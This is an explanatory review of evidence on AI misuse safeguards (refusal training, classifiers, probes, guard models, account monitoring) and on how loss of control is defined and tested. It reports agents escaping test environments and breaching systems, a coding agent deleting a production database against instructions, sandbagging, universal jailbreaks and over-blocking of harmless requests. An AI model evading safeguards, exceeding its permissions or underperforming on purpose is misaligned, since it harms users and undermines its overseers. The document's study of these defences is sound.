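# Evidence on AI misuse safeguards and on early signs of loss of control

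## What safeguards, misuse and loss of control mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which answer questions, write software and, once developers connect them to tools, work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon, and a safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Loss of control means that a model acts outside human control in a way that people cannot undo, or can undo only with enormous difficulty. This could happen without a malicious user. Researchers test whether safeguards reduce misuse and whether models are acquiring what they would need to escape control.

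Both questions are hard to answer directly, because the attacks that a safeguard prevented can't be counted and nobody wants to wait for a loss of control to find out whether one is possible. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but there were also some real incidents in 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

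### One harmful request and the safeguards in its way

The earliest safeguard is to filter the text on which a model is trained, so that it never learns, for example, the science needed to help someone with no laboratory training grow a dangerous virus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, a review with advisers from 30 countries, judge that filtering may work better against complex harmful abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Presumably this is because weapons work depends on specialised documents that a filter can find, whereas insults can be made from ordinary words. Filtering is limited by scale, since nobody can check every document in such a large training set. It can also remove useful abilities, because honest programmers need the same strong coding skills that attackers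 want.

If the knowledge did get through, the next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to resist those attacks. The model will then probably refuse the person in the example, who asked plainly. But the knowledge is still in the model's parameters, and a more skilful person may be able to extract it.

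A classifier is a separate automated system that scores requests or answers during use and blocks those it rates as harmful. Because it sits outside the model, it can stop an answer that the model has already produced. However, developers may design a classifier for a single category of harmful request, which leaves other categories much more accessible, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute is a government body, and its report draws on two years of testing more than 30 models released up to October 2025.

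In monitoring, human or automated reviewers look for signs of misuse across conversations, accounts and time. They usually see an answer too late to withhold it, but they can stop the user's next step. For example, a single question about cell culture means little, but if a month of questions drifts from cell culture towards one particular pathogen, the developer can close the account.

Access rules determine who can use a model and in what form. If a developer limits its strongest biology features to vetted laboratories, the person in the example can't use them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or use an interface that lacks some safeguards may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

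None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers stack them, a strategy that engineers call defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three safeguards each let through one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. It is doubtful, though, that the failures are independent. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers a request it would otherwise decline. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a category. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, including systems with several layers, which suggests that an expert with enough time can get past all the layers together.

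Most of these safeguards also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can then switch off classifiers and remove refusals with a little further training, and the developer can't see their conversations to monitor them. Researchers have tried to make models unlearn dangerous material, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) say that filtering training data, the first safeguard developers apply, is currently the hardest to remove after release.

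### What the tests count

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on a fixed set of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. If 30 attempts out of 200 succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate means little without knowing how many tries the attacker had. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. With ten tries, attackers succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a table could list the same model at 7% or 50%.

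The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. It matters alongside the attack success rate because a safeguard that blocked every request would reduce attack success to zero but make the service useless. Suppose a classifier blocks one in a thousand harmless requests on a service that receives ten million of them a day. It would wrongly block 10,000 requests daily. If the service also received 100 harmful requests that day and the classifier caught them all, about 99% of the requests it blocked would still be harmless. Developers can make the classifier less strict, but it then misses more harmful requests.

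Uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. An accurate answer that anyone could find in a textbook therefore gives no uplift. In one study, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of those who had only the internet. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If, say, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a factor of 4.7 would bring the other group to about 54%, since odds of one to four become odds of roughly 1.2 to one. Writing a feasible protocol is also still some way short of recovering the virus.

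All capability results depend on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out what a model can do, using tools, prompts and computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, without changing the model itself, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unoptimised one used. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's limited effort as much as the model's limits, and a determined attacker may put in more effort than the tester did.

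### Degrees of loss of control

Misuse has a fairly settled meaning, but definitions of loss of control vary. In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the EU AI Act, it means risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A case from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these definitions differ. A coding agent wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the Code's definition, but not under the report's, because people had no trouble regaining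 control.

Stix and her colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research propose measuring loss of control by degree instead of setting a single threshold. They grade events by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it requires people both to stop the AI system from doing more and to halt any process it has already started. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the cost of the outcome.

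Deviation, the mildest degree, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which Stix and colleagues got by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. A 2011 US government risk assessment used that threshold to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The obvious case is human extinction, which accounts for four of the 12 scenarios.

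This works well as a vocabulary but is shakier as a measurement, as the researchers largely concede. They had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal of their graph, which cannot show a very severe event that people could stop within an hour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates the bounded degree as high severity with low persistence. This is neater but changes the meaning slightly, since the original describes bounded events as hard to contain.

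The choice of definition affects public debate. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that he was referring to the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems that summer. His claim would hold under the Code's wording, but not under the stricter wording if OpenAI regained control with bearable losses, as it appears to have done. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces a more modest term, "control incident", for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The term covers the events of 2026 regardless of how hard it is to recover from them.

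Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight, for example by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, or because the results look trustworthy, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Bengio and colleagues, in their chapter on loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues consider only active loss. This is understandable, because passive loss is a change in the institution that relies on a model, which a test of the model can hardly reveal. Reassuring test results would therefore not show whether passive loss was occurring.

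### Capability and propensity

Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires three conditions at once: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and someone has deployed it where it has, or can get, the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing may run on the same model, but only the agent has a ready means of starting new computers and copying files to them.

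Capability is what a model can do when asked, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of capability, shows the difference. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that some models can sandbag subtly when a tester tells them to. In its ordinary testing runs, on models up to late 2025, it had not detected any model sandbagging unprompted. The first result alone would alarm people and the second would reassure them, so an accurate account of these models includes both.

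A precursor is a measurable capability or behaviour that a loss-of-control scenario would require, and that testers look for as an early warning. Capabilities are much easier to test than propensities, because the tester can give the model the task directly. To test a model's propensity to behave in a certain way, the tester has to leave out the instruction and watch for behaviour that may be rare, in a model that may recognise that it is being tested. This makes an absence of bad behaviour hard to interpret. Stix and colleagues think capabilities and propensities are both too poorly understood to base policy on, and recommend that governments focus for now on what people control directly: where a system runs, what tools it has and what it has permission to do.

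An AI system that is capable of undermining human control can still pose a risk even if it has no propensity to do so. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could instruct it to, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free of human control. In that case, safeguards against misuse also serve as safeguards against loss of control.

### Why the two kinds of evidence belong together

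That overlap is one reason to read the two bodies of evidence together. Uuk and colleagues likewise observe that persuasion and self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running) appear in accounts of both misuse and escape. The testers overlap too, since the UK AI Security Institute both attacks developers' safeguards and measures the abilities a model would need to evade control.

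Developers combine capability tests and safeguard tests in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards their models need. A capability test determines which safeguards are required, and a safeguard test shows whether the developer has met the requirement. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Frameworks that cover autonomy also set a capability threshold that triggers further precautions. Casper and Mindermann describe such thresholds as early warnings or red lines.

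Both kinds of test also require drawing conclusions about rare, severe events from a limited number of trials. If 300 runs pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a service with millions of users, that rate would mean a great many failures. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the larger uncertainty. None of the 19 studies of loss-of-control properties that Uuk and colleagues examined gave strong grounds for applying its findings to real deployment.

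Numbers from safeguard tests and precursor tests have to be read differently because only safeguard tests involve a human adversary. That person adapts to each refusal and tries again, so the result depends on their skill, patience and budget. A precursor test measures the model itself, and testers often switch safeguards off because a refusal would look like an inability. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, describes cyber tests of July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. It sensibly warns against treating the results as a failure rate for products on sale.

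The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make the same distinction, calling an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident. If an outsider hijacks an agent, the incident therefore counts as misuse, even if the damage looks identical to that of a control incident.

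The division has become harder to maintain in practice because some problems now start before a model has any users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development, and that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing those risks. According to gHale's summary in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the US guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A classifier on a public chatbot or a review of customers' accounts gives no protection in these cases.

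## Refusal training and classifiers

Developers add classifiers to refusal training because a persistent attacker can usually get past refusal training alone. Classifiers add protection, but they block some harmless requests and use extra computing power.

### How a model learns to refuse

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the main model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a nerve agent, the main model becomes more likely to refuse such requests, including many that no rater saw.

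Rating by hand is slow and raters disagree about borderline cases, so developers also train models on written policies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI system rates answers by comparing them against a list of written principles. A developer that changes its policy can then produce new ratings without going back to thousands of people. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues call this kind of training the first line of defence against misuse, but judge that neither human nor AI feedback is yet robust enough to prevent all of it.

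In adversarial training, the developer collects prompts that have fooled the model and pairs each with the refusal it should have produced. This works well on the collected attacks and probably on close variants, but attackers can write new ones that differ more. The developer also has to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal overdose, or the model will learn to refuse whole subjects.

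### What a refusal rate measures

Testers measure refusals by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) describe several such lists in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. For example, SorryBench has 450 unsafe instructions in 45 classes, plus 20 ways of rewording them, and HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal, because a model may apologise and then answer, or agree to help and then offer nothing useful. In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by putting each question to a version of the model without refusal training. They built a checklist of key facts from its answers, and an automated grader counted how many of those facts appeared in the answer under test. The results depended heavily on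 the pass mark. In nine of 113 jailbreak reports, the model answered more than six of the ten test questions when a pass required only half the unrestricted model's detail, but it never answered more than five in any report when a pass required all of it.

A high refusal rate on plainly worded requests is poor evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. The rate is an average over requests the tester chose, but an attacker chooses their own and needs only one wording that works. Sharma and colleagues tested jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training but no classifier. The model refused only 14% of the attempts, a weakness that a test on plain requests would not have revealed. The figure somewhat understates the model's resistance, because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful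 answer from an unrestricted model.

In another comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested a random tenth of the prompts that people had written while attacking a guarded model. About 16% of these got a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, and about 14% from a model with it. Refusal training stopped roughly one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. The attackers had often made their questions look innocent to get past the classifiers, which presumably also made refusal training less effective.

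A model may also answer a request that it can recognise as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models whether requests were harmful, and separately sent them the same requests as an ordinary user would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it had correctly labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This suggests that much of the weakness is in failing to refuse requests that the model can recognise as harmful, which is a good argument for using a separate system to identify them.

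### From a written policy to a blocked request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of such a system. They start from what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a policy in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemical weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content, because without it the classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemistry.

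The developers then use the policy to generate training data. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the policy, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors. Because the generated examples are synthetic, the developers can cover a new danger by editing the policy and generating a new set, without waiting for examples from real attackers.

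With these examples the developers fine-tune a language model to produce a score. An input classifier scores the user's prompt. An output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, updating its estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word). After *t* tokens, the score is the estimated probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given the part written so far:

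p(harmful | token 1, ..., token *t*)

The system blocks the answer as soon as this score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the score goes 0.02, 0.05, 0.40, 0.85 over four sentences. The user would see roughly the first three sentences before the answer stopped. Scoring the answer as it is written lets the service show it word by word, but the system can't undo the user's reading of text shown before the block.

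Developers need examples of both attacks and ordinary use to set the threshold, which depends partly on how many harmless users they are willing to turn away. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

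### How well Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grader, and their answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

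However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. This version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons questions from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the model with it took 23.7% more compute.

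The two results, often quoted together, describe different systems. People attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, while the practical version faced a fixed set of automated attacks. Some of those attacks were of types not in its training data, which makes the test stronger, but none came from a person who could study this version's refusals and adapt.

Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. This caught more but took 50% more compute. They made up for the added compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive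 one.

Paid attack programmes tested four safeguard designs. To count as "high-risk", a jailbreak had to get the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per 100,000 attack queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
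| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. The final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model if the last generation added about 24%, the figure Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs. The refusal rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.05% when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which makes the fall look larger. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

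Limited evidence suggests that the final system is harder to break. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers had also changed the payments, half of the questions and the model behind the classifiers. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants had found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

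A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's capabilities less.

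### Probes that read the model's internal activity

The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

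score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed *x* to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

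Training a probe to work while a model is writing is harder than the formula suggests, because each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as partly suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so passages the probe already scores as harmless hardly affect its training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a block.

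Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are designed to detect cyber misuse from the user's input alone. Cyber misuse is hard to classify because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and found that the usual designs failed on very long ones, such as a request buried in hundreds of thousands of words of code. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a few harmful lines until it is lost. Their preferred design calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

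| Test | Probe that averages the whole prompt | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plainly worded attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
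| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Looking for the highest score raises the risk of false alarms in longer prompts, which offer more chances for one. One such design missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

The preferred probe performed about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash did slightly better than either alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap, however. Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

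Kramár and colleagues measured missed attacks and false alarms, not how much the probes reduced the attack success rate on Gemini, so their results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The closest comparison is the last row of the table, which covers rewritten requests that an automated grader had confirmed led to harmful answers. The preferred probe missed more than two in five of them. The researchers say their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their choice of threshold contributes to the misses, because they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

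### Guard models that companies can buy

Anthropic and Google built classifiers for their own models. A company that puts a chatbot on its website is more likely to use a ready-made guard model, which outsiders can test. Mariaccia and colleagues tested five: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit. For comparison, they simply asked general-purpose models whether a request was harmful. The test had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions, covering 11 categories of harm.

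The general-purpose models did better than the specialised products on the researchers' combined score. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful requests, disguised or not, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, detected nearly as many harmful requests but flagged 18.9% of harmless ones, and it relied on a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests, and none at all in nine of the 11 categories, including weapons and hacking.

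Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability, because a system that has learned the surface features of known jailbreaks doesn't understand what the user wants. The LLM Guard result supports this, but the comparison is partly unfair. Meta designed Prompt Guard, for example, to detect attempts to manipulate a model, not to flag plainly worded requests. GPT-4 also labelled the test prompts first, and people checked only the borderline and harmful ones. The researchers kept a separate evaluation set to limit this problem, but GPT-4's low false positive rate may still partly reflect agreement with its own labels.

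The study measured detection on single prompts, so it does not show how often attacks succeed against a model with and without a guard. Better detection also costs more. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the one being checked to check every conversation could double the cost of the service. Constitutional Classifiers are a middle option, general-purpose models that developers have specialised with synthetic data, but Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to them. Outsiders could therefore compare the weaker products more easily than the ones that protect the most capable models.

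### Why most alarms are false

The earlier example of ten million daily requests assumed that the classifier caught every harmful one. If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1% catches an average of 9.5 harmful requests (10 × 0.95). It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001), so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

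In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Because *h* is so small, better detection barely changes the result, but cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave about 100 false alarms and raise the share of flags that are correct to nearly 9%. This is why developers work so hard to lower the false positive rate by fractions of a percentage point. Because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, Cunningham and colleagues can also use the share of all traffic their system refuses as a stand-in for its false positive rate.

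The same arithmetic explains the appeal of a cascade. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 of every million requests. Blocking all of them would be intolerable, but the second stage clears most of them without the users noticing, and the system refuses only about 500.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it blocks one answer, a thousand people in a million are briefly annoyed. If it closed accounts automatically, about a thousand innocent customers would lose access for every nine or ten people it correctly flagged. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a user, so developers look for patterns across an account before taking stronger action.

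### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this margin was larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any of its earlier models. Anthropic published this account as the model returned from a suspension of more than two weeks.

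In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing working exploits for software flaws, are normal in professional security testing but dangerous when attackers do them. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other widely available models can find. Benign uses include debugging and secure coding. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block everything in the first two categories and, as a safety margin, a large fraction of low-risk dual uses and some benign uses.

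The classifier may misjudge where the boundary between acceptable and dangerous requests lies, so Anthropic also blocks a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. If the threshold were exactly at the boundary, any small error or minor jailbreak would let something dangerous through. With the margin, a minor jailbreak lets through only requests that were probably harmless anyway. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor in this sense. The argument is sensible for narrow jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak would let through dangerous requests as well as those in the margin.

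Misuse filters also block honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, as reported in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A rate near 5% would be up to a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier model, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

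Users can work around a block they know about, but Fortune (2026) reported that the model also silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, so researchers might get weaker answers without knowing why. After strong complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened. Silent downgrading may make it harder for an attacker to learn which requests are restricted, but it also prevents honest users from trusting that a poor answer reflects what the model can do.

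Anthropic has both widened and narrowed the margin since launch. In response to the jailbreak report that led to the suspension, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. In August it narrowed the margin for biology. It rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

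The biology update suggests that an overly broad policy caused much of the original blocking of harmless requests, and that better drafting and training could reduce it. It is less clear whether the change also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous material, but gives no miss rate to compare with the 85% figure.

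### When a second layer multiplies protection

Stacked safeguards multiply their protection only if they fail independently, in which case two that each miss 5% of attacks would both miss only 0.25%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 5%. The cases in between depend on the correlation ρ between the two sets of misses. For miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of attacks that gets past both is

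*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% of attacks get past both, roughly ten times as many as if the failures were independent. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates without checking the correlation could badly underestimate how many attacks get through.

Two classifiers that share training data or come from similar models will probably have somewhat correlated errors, because the same unusual wording will confuse both. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores their classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The scores of two text classifiers were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with those of the better text classifier. Averaging the probe with that classifier also reduced attack success much more than averaging the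 two text classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the benefit probably came from the probe's use of the model's activations. This is good evidence that different kinds of safeguard fail differently, but it does not show that they fail independently.

A second layer's value depends on the share of attacks it stops among those that got past the first. On the prompts sampled by Sharma and colleagues, adding an input classifier cut attack success from about 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks. That rate applies to a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who can see which attempts succeed will search for prompts that defeat both classifiers at once, which makes the classifiers' failures more correlated than they were in that set.

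In a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. Adding a stage therefore makes misses more likely. If each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, the cascade would miss 5% + 95% × 5%, or nearly 10%. Developers compensate by setting the first stage to flag very readily. The cascade reduces false alarms, because the system refuses a harmless request only if both stages wrongly flag it.

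Layers can also share a fault unrelated to their accuracy. During the attack programme for the prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which sent the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer as harmful.

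## Monitoring use over time and restricting access

Monitoring a user's requests over time can catch someone who assembles something harmful from harmless-looking requests, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time would miss. In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people ask such questions for innocent reasons, and some probably ask all three. A monitor that considered these questions together might have given a reviewer reason to look at the account, but hardly proof of a plan.

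### From an automated flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's team investigates misuse of its Claude models. A case usually starts with a flag from an automated tool, although some leads come from enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. An account may hold thousands of requests, far too many for a person to read, so they have to be condensed. For a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic summarized each one.

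A human investigator then works out what the user was doing and distinguishes criminals from security testers who have the owner's permission, since the two may send nearly identical requests. Where the evidence allows, the investigator also tries to identify the person or group behind the account. If the misuse is real, the company bans the account, and in serious cases it informs the victims and the authorities. It can also use the case to improve its other safeguards. For example, after studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the warning signs it had found.

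A ban cuts off an account and not a person, who may open another account or move to another developer's model.

### How to score a monitor

Monitors have the same trade-off between missed misuse and false alarms as classifiers, so researchers compare their detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. False alarms from monitors also take up investigators' time. Suppose a service has a million active accounts, 100 of which are misusing it, and its monitor detects 90% of these at a false positive rate of 1%. Investigators would receive 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. One investigator reviewing 50 accounts a day would need roughly 200 working days to get through them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the review would take about 22 days.

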